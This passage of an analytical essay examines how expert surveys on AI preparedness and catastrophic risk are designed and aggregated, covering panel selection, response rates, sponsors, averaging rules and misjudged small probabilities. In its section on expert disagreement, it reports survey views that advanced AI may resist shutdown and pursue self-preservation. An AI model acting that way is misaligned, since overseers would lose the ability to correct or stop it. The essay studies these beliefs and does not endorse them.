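Rating a government's readiness for an AI-assisted attack on a town's water supply takes several kinds of knowledge. One is technical, such as whether today's models can find a flaw in the software that runs the pumps. Another is legal, such as whether a minister can order the developer to close the attacker's account. The third is how agencies behave in a crisis, such as whether the health ministry and the cybersecurity agency would share what they know or argue about who is in charge. AI researchers tend to have the technical knowledge, lawyers the legal knowledge, and people who have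 worked through several emergencies the knowledge of agencies, but few people have all three.

Saeri and colleagues required members of their Delphi panel to have either at least two years in a relevant role, for instance at an AI laboratory, a think tank or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. They checked this with screening questions at the start of the survey. These criteria select people who have studied how AI causes harm, but someone could meet them with three widely read papers and no experience of a government emergency. The experts also decided for themselves which of the 24 risks they knew well enough to rate.

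Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sought people with significant experience in a national security field such as intelligence, military planning or diplomacy, so their respondents have inside knowledge of the US government. The panel includes generals, but more respondents named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise (55 percent) than defence and weapons (35 percent) or intelligence (16 percent).

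The last two columns of the table are inferences from the respondents' jobs and fields, not from any test of what they knew.

| Panel | What qualified people | Strongest knowledge | Probably thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Two years in a relevant role, or three research contributions | How AI causes harm | How agencies behave in a crisis |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Significant national security experience | How the US government works | Technical detail of AI systems |
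| Good Ancestors | Expertise in AI, policy, cybersecurity, national security or law | AI and the law | How agencies behave in a crisis |
| CFR | Membership of CFR or of a network of foreign policy institutes | International relations | AI capabilities and domestic law |
| AXA | Mostly employment at the insurer | Risk in general | AI capabilities and regulation |

In an adequacy survey, each respondent rates the whole government, even on matters outside their field. An AI researcher who ticks "inadequate" may be guessing about the law, and that guess counts as much as a lawyer's reading of it. Some of these guesses are about plain facts, such as whether the minister has the power to close the account. One competent lawyer could probably find that out in an afternoon, and the answers of 63 other experts would add very little.

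Researchers could instead ask each group only about the part it knows. Suppose engineers thought the attack feasible, lawyers found no power to stop it, and emergency planners expected two days of confusion. The government would then know what to fix, which it couldn't learn from a single percentage.

### Who is invited, who accepts and who answers

Selection happens in three steps. Researchers choose whom to invite, some of those people accept, and those who accept may skip some questions.

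Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others (snowball sampling). This is a practical way to reach senior officials, but people tend to recommend colleagues who share their interests. Eighty-five percent of the respondents already worked on AI risks and opportunities. An emergency manager who had never worked on AI was unlikely to get an invitation, even though they might know how agencies cope with an unfamiliar threat.

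Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals. They also recruited through snowball sampling and professional networks, and let experts nominate themselves through a public form, which mostly attracts people who care about AI risk.

Of the 350 people invited to take the American survey, 111 (32 percent) completed it. Saeri and colleagues could track invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 (20 percent) completed theirs. About 109 of the 272 panel members therefore came through the form or untracked networks, and there is no response rate for them.

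A low response rate skews a survey's results if sceptics decline because they think the subject is hype, but not if people decline for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as a busy month. Suppose one in five invited experts answers, and those who do put the chance of some catastrophe at 20 percent on average, while the rest would have said 5 percent. The average for everyone invited would be 8 percent, below the 10 percent line that Saeri and colleagues use as a reference. They acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

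In their foreword to the American report, Shanahan and Reiner write that the sample size was meant to keep the group from being "overly biased in either direction". A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct a bias in who accepts the invitation. If worried people are twice as likely to accept, inviting 3,500 people instead of 350 produces ten times as many respondents with the same bias.

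The third step affects one of the American report's most striking findings. Shanahan and Reiner write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050, at or above the level they find acceptable. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers about both the risk and the acceptable level, and about 34 of them put the risk that high. That is 61 percent of the people who answered both questions, but 31 percent of the panel. Many of the others wouldn't name an acceptable level of risk, and some may have thought that no number made sense.

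The Australian results may have a smaller gap of the same kind, because a few of the 64 experts may have skipped the question about measures against loss of control. The results report that 93 percent called those measures inadequate, but 59 people out of 64 would round to 92 percent and 60 would round to 94.

### What a margin of error covers

If we treat the Australian figure as 60 people out of 64, the ordinary 95 percent interval runs from about 85 to 98 percent. If someone repeatedly drew 64 names at random from a complete list of Australian experts and calculated an interval each time, at least 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true share for the whole list. But no such list exists, and the interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for bias in who received an invitation or who accepted.

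If Australia's experts were evenly split, a result of 60 to four would require those who thought the measures inadequate to be 15 times as likely as the others to end up on the panel. That is a large difference, even for a survey by an advocacy charity. For unreliable agent actions, where about 50 of the 64 chose "inadequate", they would need to be only about three and a half times as likely. A difference of that size is easier to imagine, particularly if word of a survey spreads among people who already worry about AI.

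The number of people invited to the American survey is known, so the possible effect of nonresponse can be calculated. Fifty-nine percent of respondents named speed of response as one of the most significant gaps, or about 65 people if all 111 answered the question. The views of the other 239 people invited are unknown. The share among all 350 would be 19 percent if none of those 239 would have named it, and 87 percent if all of them would have. The usual confidence interval is much narrower, about 50 to 68 percent, because it treats the 111 as a random sample.

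Neither end of the wider range is likely. Among those who answered, 59 percent chose speed. For speed to be the majority choice of all 350, about 46 percent of those who didn't answer would have to choose it too. It would therefore keep its majority if support were moderately lower among those who didn't answer, but not if it were much lower. Even the wider range covers only people on the invitation list, who may not be typical of American national security officials.

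### Sponsors and shared teams

An organisation that pays for or runs a survey can influence it by choosing the topic, questions and invitees and by writing the press release, without changing anyone's answers. Good Ancestors ran the Australian survey while coordinating a campaign for an AI Act, so it had a reason to want the result it got. The experts' answers may still be sincere and correct, but they would be more persuasive if someone without a position on the law had chosen the panel and the five threats.

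The Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligent AI prohibited for now, helped fund the American survey and was also a partner in it. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's independence policy, the authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and supporters don't determine the conclusions. The results offer some evidence that the policy worked. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the finding that most respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent, which campaigners against superintelligence are unlikely to welcome.

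The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the analysis or the reporting. A bank has no obvious reason to exaggerate AI risk. It might prefer responsibility to fall on AI developers rather than on the companies that use their models. The panel did assign developers a large share of the responsibility, but many people with no connection to banking would do the same.

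Alexander Saeri is not the only person who appears in more than one project. The Delphi study's contributing authors, many of whom served on its panel, include Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author of the American report, and a Greg Sadler, which is the name of the Australian report's lead author. Two people out of 272 can barely change an average. The overlap matters mainly because researchers who work together tend to have the same contacts and similar ideas about which questions to ask.

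### Whether agreement between professions is independent

Australian lawyers, former Pentagon officials, foreign policy specialists and an insurer's staff all have little confidence in governments. A defender of the surveys could reply that the same selection problem is unlikely to have distorted every panel when the panels come from such different professions.

The strength of this reply depends on how independent the panels are. Suppose each panel has a 30 percent chance of wrongly judging a well-prepared government to be unprepared. Four independent panels would all make that mistake less than 1 percent of the time. If all four took their views from the same few sources, they could all be wrong 30 percent of the time, and the other three panels would add no evidence to the first.

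The real panels lie somewhere between these extremes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues support their finding about threats to the information space by noting that the experts in the Delphi study share the concern. This support is weaker than it looks because the American report's lead author also contributed to the Delphi study. The American and CFR surveys also opened on the same day, just after the announcement of Claude Mythos, so respondents in both may have been reacting to the same news.

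CFR's foreign policy specialists and AXA's staff probably have the weakest ties to AI safety circles, so their agreement with the other panels is some independent evidence. But they also answered the vaguest questions about government. Good Ancestors asked the most direct question and has the clearest stake in the answer.

A better test would put the Australian question to people who judge governments professionally but have no role in AI policy, such as auditors and emergency managers, after a short, neutral briefing on the threats. If 80 percent of them also chose "inadequate", it would be much harder to attribute the original result to who was invited to respond.

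### Disagreement among AI experts

The term "AI expert" covers people who disagree about how AI systems will behave. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Of these, 111 answered, coincidentally the same number as in the American survey, and 87 reached the last third of the questionnaire.

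Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Field found two clusters of opinion. Some people see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can always be turned off if it misbehaves. Others expect advanced AI to act more like an agent and to develop a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers gave the claim that "we can always just turn off our AIs" an average rating of 1.29, and academics gave it 2.93, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

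The split is important for any panel that rates measures against loss of control, although Field didn't ask about governments. An expert who believes AI can be switched off may see little need for further measures, while one who expects AI to resist shutdown may find almost any government unprepared. The choice of experts could therefore affect the result for loss of control more than for an AI-assisted attack on a water plant, where the motive comes from a human attacker and both kinds of expert can see the danger.

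Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term. It refers to the tendency of AI systems with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The study's abstract overstates this lack of familiarity. It reports that only 21 percent "had heard of" the idea, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

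Less familiar respondents were also less worried. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

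This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weak. Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, yet the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety.

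Recruitment may also explain part of the link between knowing AI safety vocabulary and worrying about the risks. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the study, and they do both because of the job they chose. Probably only about eight safety researchers took part, since the published shares for each profession fit a total of 86 people rather than 111. But only 23 percent of respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so eight people could make up a third of that group.

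Field also ran a small experiment. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. None of the passages changed opinions much. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had some effect, although five minutes of reading is a weak intervention.

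The safety researchers, for their part, were less familiar than their colleagues with some standard machine learning methods. A panel of safety researchers would best understand the arguments about loss of control, while engineers might know more about how systems fail in practice. Neither group has special knowledge of what a ministry can do in an emergency.

Other surveys of AI researchers give different impressions of how worried they are. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a University College London team reports that it asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI and found little concern about existential threats. An open question like this shows what comes to mind first. A researcher who mentions disinformation might still put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent if asked for a number, and might think governments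 are equally unprepared for both.

Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which 25 percent of people in the AI industry thought companies should be allowed to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20 percent of the British public. Academics who study AI sided with the public. A panel drawn mainly from companies could therefore favour different rules from a panel of professors, even if both understood the technology equally well.

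*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the survey that Tech Brew covered, about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29 percent favoured it. Researchers' desire for caution may well be growing, but these two figures don't establish that, because someone can oppose top speed without wanting to slow down from the current pace, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researcher.

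An expert's support for slowing AI development doesn't show how they rate the government's preparedness. One researcher may want a slowdown because they think regulators can't cope, and another because nobody yet knows how to control very capable systems. A third might think the government is well prepared and want it to use its powers to slow the companies down.

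## How individual answers become one figure

Researchers combine a panel's answers into one figure, and the rule they use (the aggregation) can change that figure as much as the choice of experts does. The same five estimates of a risk can come out as 17 percent or 4 percent, depending on the rule.

### Ratings reduced to a percentage

The simplest rule is to count the answers on one side of a cutoff. Suppose ten experts in each of two invented countries rate the protection of their country's water supply on a five-point scale.

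| Answer | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|
| Fully adequate | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly adequate | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly inadequate | 7 | 1 |
| Seriously inadequate | 1 | 2 |
| Almost nothing in place | 0 | 5 |

In both country C and country D, 80 percent of experts call the measures inadequate. But most of the panel in country C would be satisfied with a few fixes, while half the panel in country D thinks the government has to start over. The 80 percent figure alone doesn't show this difference.

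The figure also depends on where the cutoff is set. In the American survey, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked the cyber respondents about AI that finds software flaws and turns them into weapons. Fifty-two percent called it a critical risk, and 90 percent called it critical or high. Both figures are correct, so people could quote whichever one supports their view.

Merging categories can also hide how strongly people hold their views. When the same researchers asked about the balance between speed and safety in AI development, 32 percent of respondents leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29 percent did the same for speed, a gap of about three people. But 12 percent strongly prioritised safety and only 2 percent strongly prioritised speed, so most of those with firm views favoured safety.

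### Scoring a top-three ranking

Several questions in the American survey asked respondents to rank their top three choices. To combine the rankings, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gave an option three points for each first place, two for each second, one for each third and none for anything lower, then averaged over respondents. By this score, AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command ranked first among military risks. For threats to national security in general, they reported the share of respondents who put each option in their top three.

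The two methods can produce different rankings. Suppose ten people rank the gaps in their government's defences. Four put slow response first and the other six leave it out, so it scores 12 points, an average of 1.2. Nine put weak laws third, for an average of 0.9. Slow response ranks higher on points, but weak laws appear in 90 percent of the top threes and slow response in only 40 percent. Points are better for finding what some people consider urgent, while the top-three share is better for finding what nearly everyone considers a problem.

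The 3-2-1-0 scale is also arbitrary. It counts a first choice as worth three third choices, though respondents never said so. An option that someone ranks fourth gets the same zero as one they consider harmless. Because each respondent has six points to give, a longer list of options lowers the average score per option even if people are just as worried.

### Three averages for probabilities

Probabilities contain more information than ratings, but there are several ways to average them. Suppose *n* experts give the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ.

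- The mean is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.
- The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, or halfway between the middle two if *n* is even.
- For the geometric mean of odds, turn each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), so that 20 percent becomes 0.25. Multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root: G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n). Then turn the result back into a probability, G / (1 + G).

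Suppose five experts put the chance of a mass poisoning through the water supply at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 60 percent. The table shows the three averages of these estimates, and how they change if one expert changes their estimate.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| Lowest answer falls to 0.001% | 17.2% | 5% | 1.8% |
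| Highest answer rises to 95% | 24.2% | 5% | 7.1% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers, so it hardly changes if the most optimistic expert lowers their estimate a hundredfold. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. This limits the effect of a typing error or an unreasonable answer, but also of an extreme answer based on real inside knowledge. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both very high and very low answers, sometimes too sensitive. If one expert answers 0 percent, the combined figure is zero whatever the others answer.

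### The case for each average

According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), the mean is the most popular way to combine expert forecasts. It is exactly right if one of the five experts has the correct probability and nobody knows which, because each figure then has a one in five chance of being correct. It also suits decisions about expected losses. An official who considers each expert equally likely to be right and wants to know how many deaths to expect should use the mean, even if one pessimist's estimate accounts for most of it.

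The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* also defends the mean. In its example, someone who knows nothing about a subject hears 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another, and can't tell whom to trust. The mean is 5.5 percent, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2 percent.

For one of their charts of when human-level AI will arrive, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each respondent's forecasts, then repeatedly picked a respondent at random and drew a year from that person's curve. With enough draws, the result is the mean of everyone's curves. If one expert were certain of 2029 and another of 2045, the result would have a peak at each year, whereas averaging their dates would give 2037, which both rule out.

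The main argument against the mean is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the evidence supports a 1 percent chance, a careless expert can be at most one point too low but up to 99 points too high, so mistakes push the average up. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain that random error pulls the mean towards 50 percent. They argue that the median avoids this problem and that averaging log odds, which gives the same answer as the geometric mean of odds, arguably does too. This matters a lot for AI catastrophes because many experts give them a small probability. But a high answer may also come from someone who has noticed a danger that the others missed, and the median discards that answer just as it would a mistake.

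Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, note that others have also recommended geometric averaging for being "externally Bayesian", which means that the result is the same whether shared evidence is used to update each expert's answer or the combined figure. If news of an attack doubled every expert's odds in the water example, the geometric mean of odds would double. The arithmetic mean would rise from 17.2 to 24.0 percent, which raises the odds by only about half.

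### Pushing the average towards 0 or 100

Some researchers then "extremise" the average, moving it away from 50 percent. The usual formula is p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a), where *p* is the average and *a* is greater than 1. This is the same as raising the odds to the power *a*.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the reason with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two in three. If they saw the same flip, two in three is also the right combined answer. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the right answer is three in four. Their forecasts are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone whether to extremise.

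Baron and colleagues tested the method on forecasts from the first year of a tournament, when 1,973 people estimated the chances of international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They took 80 questions with two possible outcomes, split the forecasters on each question into a more expert and a less expert half by self-rated expertise, and found the value of *a* that worked best. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better.

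| Forecasters and average | Best *a* | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The median did better than the mean before the adjustment but worse after it. After the adjustment, the less expert half also did better than the more expert half. Baron and colleagues suggest that people give more cautious answers when they know they are missing information, and that non-experts do this more.

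These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose *a* after they knew the outcomes. They also left out a question that seemed misleading. The average forecast on that question was on the wrong side of 50 percent, and extremising makes such a forecast worse. Other evidence supports the method, though. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, found that a similar rule with one adjustable setting beat several widely used rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 experts.

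The theory supports extremising only under certain conditions. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that when forecasters hold different amounts of information, a small amount of extremising is more likely to help than to hurt. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that a form of extremising is better than plain averaging, but for estimates of quantities rather than probabilities. When experts are overconfident, the best adjustment can be towards the middle.

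Extremising away from 50 percent can badly understate the risk of rare catastrophes. Applying the 2.43 from the tournament to the five water experts turns their mean of 17.2 percent into 2.2 percent. That adjustment makes sense only if 50 percent is a sensible starting point, and hardly anyone starts there for a mass poisoning. Suppose two experts both start from 1 percent, and each then finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 5 percent. Their combined evidence justifies a higher estimate of about 22 percent, but the formula with *a* at 2.43 would give less than 0.1 percent.

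### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

All the rules so far treat experts as equals. Roger Cooke's "Classical Model" gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For example, in a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016.

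The experts give a range for each seed question, usually with a 5 percent chance that the true value lies below it and a 5 percent chance that it lies above. The organisers then calculate two scores for each expert. Statistical accuracy measures whether the true values fall inside the ranges about as often as they should. An expert whose 90 percent ranges miss seven times out of ten gets a score close to zero. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, and is included because anyone can capture the true value with a wide enough range. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and anyone below a cut-off for accuracy gets no weight. The organisers use these weights to average the experts' answers to the questions they want answered.

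*Expert Elicitation* reports that, in 33 studies that tested experts this way, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

Colson and Cooke tested whether the weights help on new questions by setting them with 80 percent of the seed questions in each of the 33 studies and applying them to the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) updated the analysis to cover 49 studies and 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of the studies.

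A method wins here if its accuracy multiplied by its informativeness is higher. The performance-weighted answers had slightly lower statistical accuracy, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, but they won because their ranges were much narrower. An engineer choosing the thickness of a wall may welcome that trade, but a government preparing for a catastrophe might reasonably prefer a wider range that is more likely to contain the truth.

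Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.65 times as large as those from performance weighting, and 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. They describe the first figure as a 65 percent reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 is a reduction of about 39 percent. Most of that reduction came from asking for ranges and combining them with equal weights. Performance weighting removed only about 12 percent of the remaining error.

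Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both evaluations, so other researchers' results matter. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen, who first questioned how well the weights would work on new questions, tested them on 14 earlier studies. He removed one seed question at a time and predicted it using weights based on the others. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke objects that this test is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert got wrong raises that expert's weight in predicting it. The objection is sound, but performance weights still did worse than equal weights in one of the 33 studies, however many seed questions the researchers used to set them.

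For AI preparedness, organisers could ask how many water utilities reported an intrusion last year, or how long the cybersecurity agency took to issue its last ten warnings. The answers would show which experts know the system and how honest they are about what they don't know, but an expert who does well may still judge unprecedented disasters poorly. The method also works better for estimates than for adequacy ratings, because there is never a true value to check a rating of "adequate" against.

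### A median between two camps

The median answer in the American survey was a 33 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but the answers varied widely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that they clustered at both ends, with a quarter of respondents answering 15 percent or less and another quarter 75 percent or more. Saying that national security experts "see a one in three chance" of losing control therefore describes a view that few of them seem to hold.

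A median that falls between two camps is also unstable. If five people on a panel of 11 say 15 percent, one says 33 and five say 75, the median is 33 percent. If one person then moves from the low camp to the high camp, the median jumps to 75 percent, while the mean rises only from 44 to 49 percent.

The camps may have disagreed about AI, or they may have understood the question differently, since "outside human control" is as open to interpretation as the Australian survey's "escaping human control". Many respondents seem to have had something milder than mass death in mind. Eighty-seven percent put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10 percent or higher, but only 26 percent gave a chance that high to AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050, even though the second question covered a longer period. If the same people answered both questions, at least six in ten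 gave loss of control a chance of 10 percent or higher but gave such a catastrophe a lower one.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues publish the whole distribution and mention the clustering next to the median. The distribution is more useful to a government than the median. Planning for a 33 percent chance could satisfy neither group, while finding out why one group estimates 15 percent and the other 75 percent might show which facts would settle their disagreement.

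### Experts who read the same sources

Averaging experts' answers cancels out much of their individual error but none of the error they share. Suppose 30 percent of the variance in each expert's error comes from reports and news stories they have all read, and 70 percent from things particular to that expert. Averaging 64 experts reduces the individual part from 70 percent to about 1 percent, but the shared part stays at 30 percent. The panel's average then has about 31 percent of one expert's error variance, about the same as the average of three fully independent experts.

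A standard formula gives the effective number of independent experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *n* is the number of experts and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With 64 experts and an *r* of 0.3, the result is 64 / 19.9, or about 3.2.

| Average correlation | 10 experts | 64 experts | 272 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 64 | 272 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
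| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, however large the panel is, so a correlation of 0.3 limits it to 3.3. Recruiting people with different sources helps more than recruiting more people. If the 64 experts came from two groups of 32, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between them, the effective number would be 6.2 instead of 3.2. Adding 64 more people like those on the original panel would raise it only from 3.2 to 3.3.

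The formula assumes that researchers take a plain average with equal weights, that the experts' errors are equally large on average, and that the quantity has a true value. It fits a probability or a death toll better than an adequacy rating, which depends partly on the standard each expert applies. It also applies only when the aim is to learn about the world. If researchers want to know what experts think, all 64 opinions count, wherever they came from.

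Nobody knows *r* for panels on AI preparedness, and the 0.3 is only an illustration. Researchers can't work it out from agreement on a single question, because experts may agree because they are all right or because they share a mistake. They would need many questions with known answers, such as Cooke's seed questions. Cooke and colleagues cite an analysis of older studies in which very few experts had strongly correlated errors. That is encouraging, but those experts answered questions in other fields, and even a correlation of 0.1 would give the 64 Australian experts the weight of about nine independent ones.

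## How far expert judgement can be trusted on rare catastrophes

No rule for combining expert judgements can make up for experts never having had the chance to learn from their mistakes. Weather forecasters find out every day whether it rained, but an expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent may work for a whole career without finding out whether 1 percent or 40 percent would have been a better estimate.

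### Calibration and scoring

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage they give. But well-calibrated forecasts aren't always useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

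Researchers therefore also use scoring rules, which grade each forecast once the outcome is clear. The Brier score for a single yes-or-no event is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Forecasters get the best average score by giving the probability they believe.

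Catastrophes are too rare for outcomes to show quickly which expert's estimate is more accurate. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 5 percent. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 95 percent under the first estimate and 77 percent under the second. After five such years, someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely should be only 55 percent confident in the lower one. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take about 71 years without a catastrophe, and AI will not stay the same for that long.

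Scoring can even reward the wrong person, because whoever called a catastrophe impossible has the best record until one happens. In each year without one, that person gets a perfect zero, while an expert who said 1 percent scores 0.0001 and one who said 5 percent scores 0.0025.

Researchers can partly test forecasts of rare events by pooling many different ones. If forecasters give each of 1,000 events a 1 percent chance, about ten should happen, and if only one does, their estimates were too high. But someone with a good record on bank failures and burst dams might still be bad at judging AI, and nobody could collect enough cases to test one-in-a-million forecasts.

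### Errors in judging small probabilities

People, including experts, also judge small probabilities badly for reasons unrelated to AI. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked mental health clinicians how likely particular patients were to harm someone. The clinicians gave lower probabilities when the answer scale had small steps near zero than when it rose in steps of ten.

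The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of about 5 percent, while those who saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median below one in a million.

The Delphi study of 24 risks may have had a similar problem, because its experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 would have to enter 0 or 1 unless the form accepted decimals, and entering 1 would overstate that chance a hundredfold.

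For a government facing a catastrophe that would kill a million people, a 1 in 100 chance means 10,000 expected deaths, while a 1 in 10,000 chance means 100. But both chances feel small, and people tend to treat them alike. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told separate groups that the risk from a chemical plant was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The groups found the plant about equally dangerous. Their answers differed clearly only when the researchers added detailed comparisons with more familiar risks.

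Fear makes people even less sensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting an electric shock. For the $20 loss, the median answer was $1 at a 1 percent chance and $18 at a 99 percent chance. For the shock, it was $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent. An expert who dreads losing control of AI might rate a government's measures almost as harshly at a 1 percent risk as at a 30 percent risk. This could help explain why the Australian panel gave its worst adequacy rating to the threat it considered least likely to cause harm.

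Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, but can never make it more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and gave an average of 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations, and gave an average of 0.47 percent. Similarly, experts might give a higher probability to criminals poisoning a town's water with a chatbot's help than to a mass poisoning from any cause.

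People can overrate or underrate a rare danger depending on how they learn about it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) found that people who read a description of a gamble gave its rare outcomes too much weight, while people who learned about it by trying it out gave them too little, often because they had never seen one. An AI safety researcher who spends the day reading disaster scenarios may therefore overrate the risk of disaster, and an official who has served for thirty years without one may underrate it.

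### When the reasoning may be wrong

A very low estimate is vulnerable in another way. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the chance of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the calculation and everything behind it are sound. The actual chance also depends on how likely the argument is to be flawed. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then:

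P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and gives the catastrophe only a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it does. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The report's own estimate adds very little to this, so the total is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

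One in 1,000 is a low estimate of the chance that a paper is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a model-based estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that leading ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a mistake can kill someone.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the water case, an engineer might misunderstand how malware spreads (theory), forget the maintenance laptop that connects to the pumps (model), or confuse litres with gallons (calculation). If the theory has a 99 percent chance of being adequate, the model 95 percent and the calculation 99 percent, the whole argument has a 93 percent chance of being sound.

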